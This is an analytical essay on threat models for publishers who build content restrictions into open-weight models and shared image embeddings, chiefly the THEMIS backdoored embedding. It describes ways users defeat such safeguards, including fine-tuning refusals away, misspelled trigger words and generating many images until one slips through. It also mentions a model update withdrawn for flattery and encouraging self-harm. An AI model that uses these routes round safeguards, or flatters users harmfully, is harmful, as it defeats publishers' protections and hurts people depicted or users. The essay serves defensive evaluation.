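# Threat models for publishers who restrict content in released model weights and embeddings

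## What a publisher releases, and what a threat model has to state

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Some companies keep their models on their own machines and sell access to them, while others publish open-weight models, which are files that anyone can download. Publishers of open-weight models often want to prevent certain uses, such as writing instructions for making a weapon or faking pictures of a real person. They cannot control the file after releasing it, so they have to build any restriction into it beforehand. A threat model is a description of the conditions under which that restriction should hold: who might try to defeat it, what they can and cannot do, and what would count as defeating it.

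### Weights, embeddings and add-on weights

A model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. The program converts a request into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result into words or pixels. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because many publishers release the weights but withhold the training data or code.

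Training produces the weights. The program runs on an example, a formula scores the error (the loss), and the program shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. The simplest update replaces θ, which stands for all the weights, with θ − η∇L(θ). Here L is the loss, ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to finished weights, using new examples and usually far fewer of them. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on clinical notes to teach it medicine, and someone else could use the same formula with examples that undo a restriction.

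Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For a table of weights W, it trains two thin tables, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. People share B and A as small separate files, and users can choose whether to load them into the base model.

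An embedding is smaller still. Before a model can process a word, it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the word. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a widely used family of image models, each vector has 768 entries. Users can add a vector trained to stand for a particular face or a painter's style, and use it by putting an invented word in the prompt. The published vector takes up only a few kilobytes. The base model that turns it into a picture comes from somewhere else and may already be on the user's disk. The publisher of a censored word embedding therefore controls the vector but not the software and model that use it.

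### A file and a service

Most commercial models run behind an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model by this arrangement, in which the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. A publisher who releases a model's weights gives up this control and visibility.

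*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the controls a publisher loses by releasing a model's weights. API providers commonly run separate filters that check requests and answers. A publisher can ship the same filters with the weights, but users decide whether to turn them on. The publisher also cannot patch or recall copies that users have already downloaded. The paper illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but existing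 copies would have stayed the same.

A publisher who releases a file also loses the ability to monitor its use. An API provider can log requests, notice a pattern of misuse and close an account, while the publisher of a file sees at most a download count. The publisher therefore lacks the ordinary way of finding out whether a restriction works. Casper and colleagues add that open models tend to pass between many parties, often in several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who introduced a harmful change.

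A licence can forbid uses that the released weights make possible, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that publishers can enforce one. They cite Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models Chinese military researchers allegedly used anyway. Enforcement matters more when the models are capable, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

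### What a restriction can target

A publisher may want to restrict a model's behaviour, so that the model has the relevant knowledge but declines to give it, as when a chatbot refuses a request for a poison recipe. Or the publisher may want to restrict the model's capability, so that it lacks the knowledge and its answer would be useless even if it complied. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) treats the two as separate applications, with one set of experiments on restricting weapons knowledge and another on refusals.

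If the restriction changes only the model's behaviour, the content is still in the weights, and a user who wants to get round the restriction has to change how the model responds. If the capability is missing, someone has to supply the knowledge through new training data or documents in the prompt. Outsiders cannot always tell which of these a publisher has achieved, because a model that fails a test on a dangerous subject may lack the knowledge or may hold it in a form the test did not reach. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and they leave open whether any later training can completely remove some kinds.

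A publisher may also want to forbid a combination of two concepts while permitting each one separately. For example, it may allow an image model to draw a certain politician and to draw a prison cell, but not to draw the politician in the cell. Deleting either concept would work but would also destroy legitimate uses. Leaving joint examples out of the training data may not be enough, since generative models routinely combine things that never appeared together in training, which is much of what people use them for. A restriction on a combination therefore has to interfere with the model's general ability to combine concepts.

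### Five questions and a test of success

The vocabulary for threat models in machine learning comes largely from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model to state assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the same headings in its guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) defines knowledge as what attackers can see and capability as what they can alter.

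Those headings suit a published component if they also account for the moment of release, which separates the publisher's choices from the user's. Five questions cover what the threat model has to state.

1. What does the publisher want to prevent?
2. What does the publisher fix before release?
3. What can users modify?
4. What can users extract from the component?
5. What does the threat model assume that users lack?

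An answer to the first question has to name the content and say whether the target is a behaviour, a capability or a combination. The second question covers more than the released file, because the publisher or someone else may already have released the same component without the restriction (a clean twin), which users can take instead. Modification includes changes to the weights and to what they are used with. For an embedding, the user chooses the base model, the other add-ons and the prompt. Extraction is separate because a user may be able to get withheld content out of a component without improving it or even running it as intended.

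Most of the disagreement is about the fifth question. Carlini and colleagues insist on some limit, because no defence can work against an adversary who can do anything. For open weights, the usual limit is money. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, assume an attacker with full access to the weights but exclude anyone who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model on the released model's outputs). Other limits concern data, skill or information. For example, a user who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one may not know whether an attack has worked. Well-meaning people have also weakened a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something else, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues. Rosati and colleagues therefore separate a "safety regime" of accidental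 misuse from a "security regime" of motivated attackers. A restriction that is useful against accidental misuse may be of little use against a motivated attacker.

The threat model also needs to define success for both the user and the publisher. The user succeeds only if the model produces the forbidden content and still works well otherwise, which is why Rosati and colleagues count the training needed to reach a harmful purpose without degrading the model's original performance. The publisher succeeds only if the restriction preserves permitted uses, since a file of random numbers would also block the forbidden content. Both definitions need measurable thresholds. Carlini and colleagues argue that the defender's claim must be falsifiable, and that without a threat model there may be no experiment that could contradict it, or else any experiment would. They also expect critics to judge a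 claim on its stated terms. If a publisher claims resistance to 500 updates, an attack that takes 50,000 is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

A threat model should not assume that attackers are unaware of how the defence works. Kerckhoffs's principle, formulated for military ciphers in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key. In machine learning, this means testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST includes that knowledge in its definition of a "white-box" attacker, one with full knowledge of the system. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an adversary cannot work it out by querying the system. A secret contained in published weights fails the first condition, because the publisher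 cannot change it in copies that people already have. It is doubtful that it meets the second, since users can inspect every weight.

### Why every restriction is relative to a budget

The argument that no restriction in released weights is absolute begins with the fact that the publisher moves first and only once, so the component's protection cannot improve after the day of release.

After release, users can study the file for years, fail as often as they like without anyone noticing, and apply methods that did not exist when the publisher ran its tests. NIST observes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold however much computing power the attacker has. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and later discoveries may defeat them. A company with an API can respond to such a discovery, but a publisher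 of weights can only improve the next release.

The remaining premise is that a user can train the restriction away. The user can set the weights to any values, including those of a model without the restriction. Fine-tuning is a general method for finding such values, given enough examples and computing power. In the extreme case, the user discards the published weights and trains a new model. Casper and colleagues conclude without qualification that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a publisher can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

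Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights of an open-weight model, because users must be able to run the model on their own, and doing so requires the actual weights. There are schemes for computing on encrypted weights in which only the publisher can encrypt each request. Casper and colleagues report that these schemes can practically handle models with tens of millions of weights, while current language models have billions. A user who needs the publisher for every request also does not have an open-weight model in the ordinary sense.

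The argument seems sound but weaker than it first appears, because it depends almost entirely on what counts as "enough". A user who has to train a replacement from scratch has gained nothing from the publisher, and no restriction could achieve more than that. The same is true of a user who finds it easier to get the content from a library or another model. A restriction can therefore add no more difficulty than doing without the component would, and the useful question is how close it comes to that limit. Large step counts can mislead. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of updates, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Rosati and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of methods that slow fine-tuning down, an attacker who knows enough can restore the speed with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model.

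This is why a claim of resistance makes sense only with a budget attached. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give the claim an exact form. Take a family F of permitted attacks, and let N(a) be the number of updates that attack a needs to meet the test of success. A guarantee of B updates then states that

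B ≤ min N(a), over every attack a in F.

Adding an attack to F can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a number quoted without its family means very little. Someone who tries ten attacks learns the smallest N(a) among those ten, and the true minimum over F may be far lower. Experiments can therefore show that a restriction is weak, but a good result doesn't prove that it is strong. N(a) counts from the first update, so any preparation before that needs its own entry in the budget. The step budgets of language models built to resist fine-tuning are claims of this type.

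### How often users remove restrictions

People have removed the safeguards from many released models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, gives a broader count. The firm's researchers searched the site by keyword, used a language model to sort the results, and found 12,360 repositories (project pages) published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These included 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies for ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets. The two totals differ because the first is based on tags and the second on a keyword search, and neither is a count of distinct models.

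The 10a Labs total, excluding datasets, is a little under half a percent of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) found on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. That figure understates the problem somewhat, since the site also hosts many models that never had anything to refuse. The share would be nearer 6 percent of the 200,000 or more text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues reported in mid-2025, though models added since then would lower it. Even a small share can matter, because a restriction on a published file has to hold in every copy, and a single good unrestricted version can serve everyone who wants one. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, spread over separate accounts and sites, so taking down the original leaves the copies in circulation.

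10a Labs counted only models from which someone had removed one behaviour, trained refusals. These counts do not show how well missing knowledge or blocked combinations would hold up. The publishers also may not have tried to make the refusals durable. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found mentions of choosing training data with safety in mind for six, and of training against tampering for none. Companies may have done work they did not report, but only one of the ten families, gpt-oss, came with published tests of what happens when a user tries to fine-tune the safeguards away.

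## A word embedding trained to block chosen words

*THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a restriction into a single new word for an image model. If the word stands for the Eiffel Tower, for example, users can get a picture of the tower in snow, but if they ask for the tower on fire, the model draws a red teapot. The publisher chooses the blocked words beforehand, and the paper calls this "concept censorship". Only the combination is restricted, so the same model can still draw the tower or a fire separately.

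### How Textual Inversion makes a new word

THEMIS modifies Textual Inversion, a method for teaching an image model a new word from three to five pictures. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion for things that are hard to describe precisely in a text prompt, such as a particular toy or someone's cat.

The method works on diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. During training, software mixes a picture with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and a caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, while the prompt steers the predictions.

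Once the software has looked up the vectors for a prompt's tokens (words or parts of words), a separate network called the text encoder combines them into a code for the image network. Textual Inversion adds one entry to the lookup table. The publisher invents a word, written S here, gives it a starting vector such as the one for "tower", and trains that vector alone. The weights of the text encoder and the image network stay frozen. The loss for a vector v is

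L(v) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y(v)))‖².

Here ε is the noise, and z_t is a compressed photo of the tower mixed with that noise at level t. The prompt y(v) is something like "a photo of S", with v in place of S. The text encoder is c, and ε_θ is the image network's prediction of the noise. The double bars measure the size of the error, and E averages it over photos, prompts, noise and noise levels. A vector that describes the tower well makes the noise easier to predict, so lowering the loss makes v encode more details of the tower's appearance. Gal and colleagues used 5,000 updates, which took about two hours.

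The vector's length has to match the text encoder. It is 768 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1,024 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 1,280 for Latent Diffusion, the older model that Gal and colleagues used. An embedding made for one of these models doesn't fit the others, so publishers state which base model theirs is for.

### Why people share and sell embeddings

Embeddings are so small that someone who wants to offer a hundred buildings or characters can publish a separate file for each. By contrast, *Decoupled Guidance* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes up 3.4 gigabytes. Users who download an embedding also don't have to collect pictures or run the training themselves.

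Sites such as Civitai host these files along with other add-ons for image models, and Wu and colleagues describe sharing and selling embeddings there as a new kind of business. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports that people choose add-ons on such sites by their preview pictures, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to check whether a file is safe.

The publisher worries that someone will use the file to fake a damaging picture. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. Most of the variants were LoRA files, so embeddings are probably a minor source of this harm. Many of the makers signalled that they intended sexual images, and THEMIS cannot prevent misuse that the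 publisher wants. It is for publishers who want to share a likeness but block some uses of it.

### What the threat model states

Wu and colleagues give the publisher three goals.

1. Ordinary prompts should keep working. The new word should still look like the tower (fidelity), and the rest of the prompt should still take effect (editability), so that "S in snow" has snow in it.
2. A listed word should trigger the block wherever it stands in the prompt and whatever stands around it. "A burning S" and "on fire, a photo of S" should both fail, and so should prompts that make no grammatical sense.
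3. The block should survive changes that users make to the embedding.

The first version of the paper, *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023), had only the first two goals, although it tested some changes to the embedding.

Before release, the publisher chooses the words to block and trains the embedding. The publisher also knows which base model users will load. In 2023, Wu and colleagues defined this as knowing the model's structure and weights. They considered this assumption realistic because an embedding works properly only with the model it was made for.

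After release, users can type any prompt into an unrestricted base model, and the publisher can't interfere. The publisher therefore can't restrict content by erasing a concept from the base model, because users can download the original.

Users can also tamper with the embedding by adding noise to its numbers, fine-tuning it, or deleting part of it if the new word has several vectors. They can change the vectors of ordinary words too, for example by shifting "fire" slightly in the hope that it will no longer trigger the block. An attack succeeds only if the forbidden content appears and the new word remains usable. The threat model sets no limit on the number of updates.

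The scheme's main limit is that it depends on users being unable to train an embedding of the same thing themselves, since a new embedding trained on ordinary photos would have no block in it. Wu and colleagues assume that users can't do this, mostly because they don't have the pictures or don't know how to do the training. They argue that anyone who could would have no reason to download an embedding.

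### A backdoor that the publisher plants

A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers mostly study backdoors as attacks. In one attack that Wu and colleagues describe, an attacker adds a trigger word to some captions in an image model's training data and swaps or alters the matching pictures. A model trained on this data works normally unless a prompt contains the trigger, in which case it draws what the attacker chose.

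In THEMIS, the publisher plants the backdoor, and the triggers are the words on the publisher's list. The publisher picks a target image for each listed word, and this image can be anything unrelated to the subject. The prompt "a photo of S on fire" contains both the new word S and a listed word, so the model generates the target image. A prompt with only one of the two works as usual.

The earlier backdoors were in a model's weights, but here the base model is unchanged and the whole backdoor has to fit into v. The text encoder supplies the conditional part, because v is a list of numbers and can't contain a rule such as "if fire, then teapot". The encoder computes what each word contributes based on the other words in the prompt. Training looks for a v that the encoder turns into a code for the tower with most other words and into a code for a teapot when "fire" is nearby. The backdoor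 exploits the same sensitivity to the words around S that lets an ordinary user get a tower in snow.

### The loss and the training procedure

The loss in THEMIS has two terms:

L(v) = L₀(v) + λ · [L₁(v) + L₂(v) + … + L_N(v)].

L₀ is the Textual Inversion loss from above, computed on photos of the tower. N is the number of listed words. Each of L₁ to L_N is the same kind of loss for one listed word, except that the picture is that word's target image and the prompt contains the word as well as S. If the first listed word is "burning", L₁ is low when "a photo of burning S" leads the model towards the teapot. λ sets how much weight blocking the listed words gets relative to reproducing the tower.

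Computing this loss in full is slow, because every update has to run the image network for every listed word. With ten words, Wu and colleagues found that training took nearly 5.5 times as long as ordinary Textual Inversion. They therefore use a shortcut that handles one randomly chosen case at a time. The publisher picks a number β between 0 and 1, gives v its starting value, and repeats these steps:

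1. For each example in a small batch, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below β, take a photo of the tower and an ordinary prompt. Drop or swap a few of the prompt's tokens at random, add noise to the photo, and compute the error in the predicted noise.
3. Otherwise, pick one listed word at random. Take its target image, put the listed word and S into the prompt, add noise to the image, and compute the error.
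4. Add up the errors in the batch and move v a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

In the experiments, β was usually 0.5, each batch had ten examples, and training ran for 10,000 updates, for a total of 100,000 examples. About half of them showed the tower. With ten listed words, each word would account for roughly 5,000 of the rest.

The shortcut still minimises a two-term loss on average. An example has probability β of being a photo of the tower and probability (1 − β)/N of belonging to any given listed word, so the expected loss is

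β · L₀(v) + ((1 − β)/N) · [L₁(v) + … + L_N(v)].

Dividing by β gives the original formula with λ = (1 − β)/(βN), apart from the random changes to the ordinary prompts. At β = 0.5, λ is 1/N. A longer list therefore doesn't slow each update, but each word on it has less influence on the vector. Wu and colleagues accept that the target images, such as the teapot, come out worse this way because their quality doesn't matter. They found the procedure suited Latent Diffusion better. For Stable Diffusion, they preferred to keep the two-term loss and compute the second term on a random portion of the listed words.

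The random dropping and swapping in step 2 applies only to the ordinary prompts. When Wu and colleagues trained the block on a wider range of prompts, arbitrary words began to trigger it. A likely reason is that when training pairs the teapot with many different wordings, the best-fitting vector produces the teapot almost regardless of wording.

The publisher needs the original photos and has to train the embedding from scratch, so a site like Civitai can't use THEMIS to add a block to files that other people have uploaded. The paper leaves this limitation to future work.

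### Grouping synonyms

A user who finds that "fire" is blocked can try "aflame" or "combustion". Wu and colleagues group the listed words by the distance between their embeddings, which puts words with similar meanings together, and give each group one target image. In one experiment they blocked three groups at once, related to burning, rebellion and catastrophe. An unlisted synonym can also trigger the block if its embedding is close enough to a listed word's. The researchers still advise publishers, who must choose the list themselves, to include as many synonyms as possible.

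Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that the target images compete with the photos of the subject during training, and that the new word responds much less well to ordinary prompts when different triggers share a target, although using the same teapot for every group would be simpler. The explanation is probably the same as for the varied prompts. If "burning", "rebellion" and "doomed" all lead to one teapot, a vector that produces the teapot whatever the surrounding words are fits most of the training examples.

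### How much one vector can hold

Separate target images also have a drawback, because a single vector has to fit all of them as well as the tower. In the experiment with three groups, an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out in the shape of a red teapot. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the embedding, which had 1,280 numbers. When the vector can't capture every picture, something like an average of them gives the lowest total loss.

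Any unrelated picture serves the publisher's purpose, so a teapot-shaped elephant does no harm. Damage to pictures of the tower is more serious. As Wu and colleagues added groups of 8 to 15 synonyms to the list of blocked words, the pictures looked less like the subject and followed ordinary prompts less closely, which limits the list's length in practice. They wrote in 2023 that the length "can be very limited", and dropped the "very" in the 2025 version.

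The publisher can shift the balance by changing β. A higher value means more photos of the tower in training, which improves the likeness and weakens the block. The likeness was much more sensitive to β than the block was, which suggests that an embedding learns a backdoor fairly easily. The main tests all used the same value of β and covered four kinds of forbidden content on two base models. Similarity to the subject fell in six of the eight comparisons, with the largest drop from 0.85 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Human raters judged the block successful for at least 95 percent of the pictures.

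Wu and colleagues suggest giving the new word more than one vector when the list is long. In their tests on Latent Diffusion, going from one vector to three improved the likeness and made little difference to how well the pictures followed the prompt. But Gal and colleagues, using the same base model without any block, found that a single vector matched two or three on likeness and followed prompts considerably better. Kim, Shin and colleagues went from one vector to five on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which improved likeness by about 25 percent but reduced prompt-following by about 10 percent.

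Kim, Shin and colleagues doubt that a shortage of numbers is the main problem. They measured attention, the weight that the image network gives to each word of the prompt, and found that a learned word typically received 86 percent of it. Extra vectors made the imbalance worse. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) traced a similar failure to the vector's geometric length. In the model they studied, the vectors for ordinary words have a length of about 0.4, while Textual Inversion often produces vectors longer than 20. The text encoder can barely change such a long vector in response to the words around it, so a prompt for a painting of someone's dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

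Both papers studied ordinary embeddings, so applying their findings to THEMIS is partly guesswork. A learned word that overrode the rest of the prompt would keep the fire out of the picture without any backdoor, but it would also keep out the snow. The publisher needs a vector that works normally with all the permitted words and differently with the listed ones. If the attention explanation is right, adding vectors may allow a longer list but make the permitted words harder to use.

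### How the aim differs from Glaze's

Wu and colleagues contrast their aim with that of Glaze, a tool that artists use to stop image models from copying their style (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Before the artist posts a painting online, Glaze makes a version of it in a different style. It then searches for a barely visible change to the original that makes an image model compute nearly the same internal features for the altered painting as for the restyled version. A model fine-tuned on enough of these altered paintings produces the wrong style.

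Glaze is meant to stop anyone who trains on the altered pictures from learning the artist's style, whatever they plan to do with it. That suits an artist who doesn't want imitators, but it would be useless to someone who sells an embedding of a cartoon character, because customers are paying for a good likeness. THEMIS lets customers have the likeness and tries to block only certain uses of it.

The two tools also rest on nearly opposite assumptions about users. Shan and colleagues assume that an imitator has the artist's pictures, the weights of a good base model, plenty of computing power and knowledge of how Glaze works. A user with all that could train an embedding of the same subject without the block, a possibility that THEMIS excludes. Glaze addresses the harder problem, and its results have been correspondingly weaker. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From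 Generative AI* (2024) found that its protection can fail even when the imitator does not try to bypass it.

*PersGuard* (2025) also uses backdoors for protection but puts them into the base model. If someone fine-tunes that model on protected pictures, the backdoor makes it draw, for example, a different object. This works only against users who start from the backdoored model, and anyone who has a version without the backdoor can avoid it.

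In principle, an artist could combine the first two approaches by posting only altered pictures and selling a blocked embedding trained on the originals. Users who tried to train their own embedding would then have worse training images, as long as the alterations still worked. This would not help with an embedding of the Eiffel Tower, because anyone can photograph the tower.

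## What the tests of the blocked embedding assume about users

To test THEMIS, Wu and colleagues chose four kinds of forbidden content from OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL-E: deception (such as a landmark on fire), sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. For each kind, they trained a blocked embedding and an ordinary one on two base models with different text encoders, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. They then prompted for the forbidden content with wordings held out of training.

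### How often the block worked

The main measure is the protection success rate, the share of images that people judge not to match the forbidden prompt. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a prompt for a naked person produces five red teapots, two clothed people and one naked person. The rate is 7/8, because the teapots and the clothed people all count as successes.

A hundred people aged 21 to 30 judged the images by answering questions such as whether an image showed the subject on fire. They did not know that the study was about protection, and the researchers mixed in harmless images to hide this.

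| Forbidden content | Latent Diffusion, ordinary embedding | Latent Diffusion, blocked embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, blocked embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual material | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

Even with an ordinary embedding, which has no block, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw forbidden sexual material 47 percent of the time. THEMIS raised that rate to 97 percent, so the share of images that showed the forbidden content fell from 53 percent to 3 percent. The 97 percent alone overstates the block's effect because it includes failures that would have happened anyway. With shocking content on Latent Diffusion, the rate without the block was only 2 percent, so nearly all of the protection came from the block.

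For sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1, agreement among the judges was 0.57, on a scale where 1 means they all gave the same answers and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce. Much of the disagreement was about six images that many judges thought the block should have stopped. Wu and colleagues regard low agreement as a good sign, since it means that many people found even the doubtful images harmless. This seems generous, because a fake nude can hurt someone even if half the people who see it are unconvinced, and a user choosing what to post will choose from images like these six. If an image counted as a failure whenever a large minority saw the forbidden content in it, the failure rate would probably be above 3 percent.

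### One failure in many images

Someone who runs a base model at home can generate images all night and keep only one. The extra images take only time and electricity, and the user can quickly see which ones show the forbidden scene. For this user, whether any image in a large batch gets past the block matters more than how often a single image does.

If each image fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n images is

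1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This calculation uses figures from Wu and colleagues, who do not make it themselves. At a failure rate of 3 percent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent, in 20 images and about 95 percent in 100. The user would need 33 images on average to get the first failure, compared with about two from the ordinary embedding. Multiplying the work by 18 may deter someone who is idly experimenting but would hardly deter anyone with a reason to want the picture.

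The block's failures may not be independent, because some wordings could get past it much more often than others. A user who picked one wording at random and made all 20 images with it would, on average, have less than a 46 percent chance of getting past the block at least once. But users can see their results, so they can drop a wording that keeps producing teapots and reuse one that has worked. For these users, the average rate makes the block look stronger than it is.

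The scores of 100 percent are also consistent with a small failure rate. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues generated 100 images for each prompt when they tested different positions for the blocked word in the sentence. A prompt with a true failure rate of 3 percent would produce no failures in 100 images about 5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 2 percent would do so about 13 percent of the time.

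A publisher can use a per-image rate for some purposes, such as estimating how often ordinary customers will come across an unwanted picture by accident, since those customers mostly make a few images and stop.

### Changes to the prompt, the embedding and the base model

Wu and colleagues also measured the protection success rate after various changes that users could make.

| Change | Protection success rate |
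|---|---|
| Blocked word in a different place in the prompt | 99 to 100% |
| Blocked word misspelled | 89 to 95% |
| Part of the embedding removed | 91 to 99% |
| Noise added to the embedding | about 93% at the lowest |
| Further training of the embedding | little change |
| Base model fine-tuned on explicit images | 96% |
| Base model fine-tuned on another image generator's pictures | 98% |

Misspellings set off the backdoor even though the publisher had listed only the correct spelling, so the text encoder evidently places a slightly misspelled word close enough to the original. Even so, with a blocking rate of 89 percent, about one image in nine gets through, and a batch of 20 would contain at least one failure about 90 percent of the time.

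Some of the high rates come from damage to the embedding. After the researchers removed part of it, the pictures no longer looked much like the subject, so judges had little reason to say they showed the subject in the forbidden scene. With added noise, the rate fell to about 93 percent, then rose again as the pictures lost their likeness to the subject. Under the paper's definition, an attack succeeds only if the new word stays usable, so these attacks did fail. But a high rate alone doesn't show whether the block worked or the embedding was too damaged to depict the subject.

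Wu and colleagues think the block survived fine-tuning of the base model because the fine-tuning hardly changed the text encoder, which the backdoor depends on. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the block would work on a base model with a substantially different encoder, though an embedding made for the original encoder might not work well on such a model anyway.

### Whether the user needs the blocked file

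In all of these tests, the user starts with the blocked file. Wu and colleagues assume, without testing it, that users have no other way to draw the subject. Whether that is true depends mostly on the subject.

The assumption that users lack photos is weak for a landmark, because photos of it are easy to find. The assumption that users lack the skill also fits poorly with the paper's own tests. In some of them, the user trains new embeddings or fine-tunes the downloaded one, and so lacks only the photos.

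The assumption is more plausible for a private person, a product that a company has not yet announced, or an artist's unpublished character. It is weaker for people who post pictures of themselves. Hawkins and colleagues found that many makers of models of real people reported using as few as 20 pictures, and an online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. By December 2024, 2,804 accounts had uploaded models with the tag "Celebrity" to Civitai, and almost half had uploaded only one, so the skill is not confined to a few specialists. For a user who wants to avoid the block, a LoRA add-on that draws the face would serve as well as an embedding.

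The user may not need an add-on if the base model can already depict the subject. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that a text-to-image model needs 200 to 600 training pictures to imitate a particular face or art style, depending on the model and on which of the two it is imitating. The study did not cover buildings, but the training data of a model like Stable Diffusion almost certainly contains far more than 600 pictures of the Eiffel Tower. A user can then type the tower's name instead of the embedding's new word. A blocked embedding might still offer a better likeness of the tower than the base model, but it would do little to prevent fake pictures of a fire there.

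In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues introduce the method with a better example, a building in Spain called Intempo that Stable Diffusion cannot draw from its name. They still use the Eiffel Tower as their example of deception in the experiments. Famous people are similar to the tower, since many of them probably appear in the training data more than 600 times.

A user could also find an unrestricted embedding or add-on of the same subject. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only the protected embedding is available for download. The publisher can ensure this for its own files if it never posted an unrestricted version first, but it cannot control what other people upload. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-ons on Civitai meant to reproduce identifiable people, about 15 percent of its dataset. An unrestricted embedding or add-on of a well-known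 actress very likely exists already.

A sharing site could try to delete the unrestricted versions, but it would have to find them first. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), moderation on these sites still relies heavily on what uploaders choose to provide, such as descriptions, tags and sample images. Some uploaders disguise the spellings in file names, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* had to convert these back into ordinary letters to work out whom the models depicted.

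*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the same assumptions more openly. Its method restricts LoRA add-ons and assumes an attacker who has full control of the protected file but has neither the training data nor the unprotected version. LoRAShield removes one limit of THEMIS, because a sharing site can add the restriction to someone else's file in about 14 seconds without seeing the original photos. It still can't help if the unprotected file is already circulating.

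### Whether the list covers what the publisher fears

Wu and colleagues tested the word list more thoroughly than the assumptions about access. When they blocked a single word and prompted with synonyms that weren't on the list, the block still stopped most of the images, but it worked less well for synonyms further in meaning from the blocked word, as measured by the text encoder. When they put three groups of synonyms on the list, the protection success rates were 96, 94 and 100 percent.

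The THEMIS paper acknowledges that it cannot prove the method prevents every unsafe image. It responds to the objection that users can describe a scene indirectly by arguing that indirect wording also weakens the harmful image, since the forbidden scene becomes harder to get as the phrase moves further from the blocked word.

The reply must be right at the extreme, since a phrase with no connection to fire won't produce a fire. The synonym test only partly supports it. Among the synonyms Wu and colleagues tried, the more distant ones let through more forbidden images, so the block weakened faster than the wording's ability to produce those images. The block's success rates still stayed fairly high. They suggest this is because training the block also seems to make the new word combine badly with words close in meaning to the listed one, even when the teapot does not appear. They conclude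 that THEMIS makes unsafe images much harder to produce, though still possible. That conclusion is reasonable for words close in meaning to those on the list.

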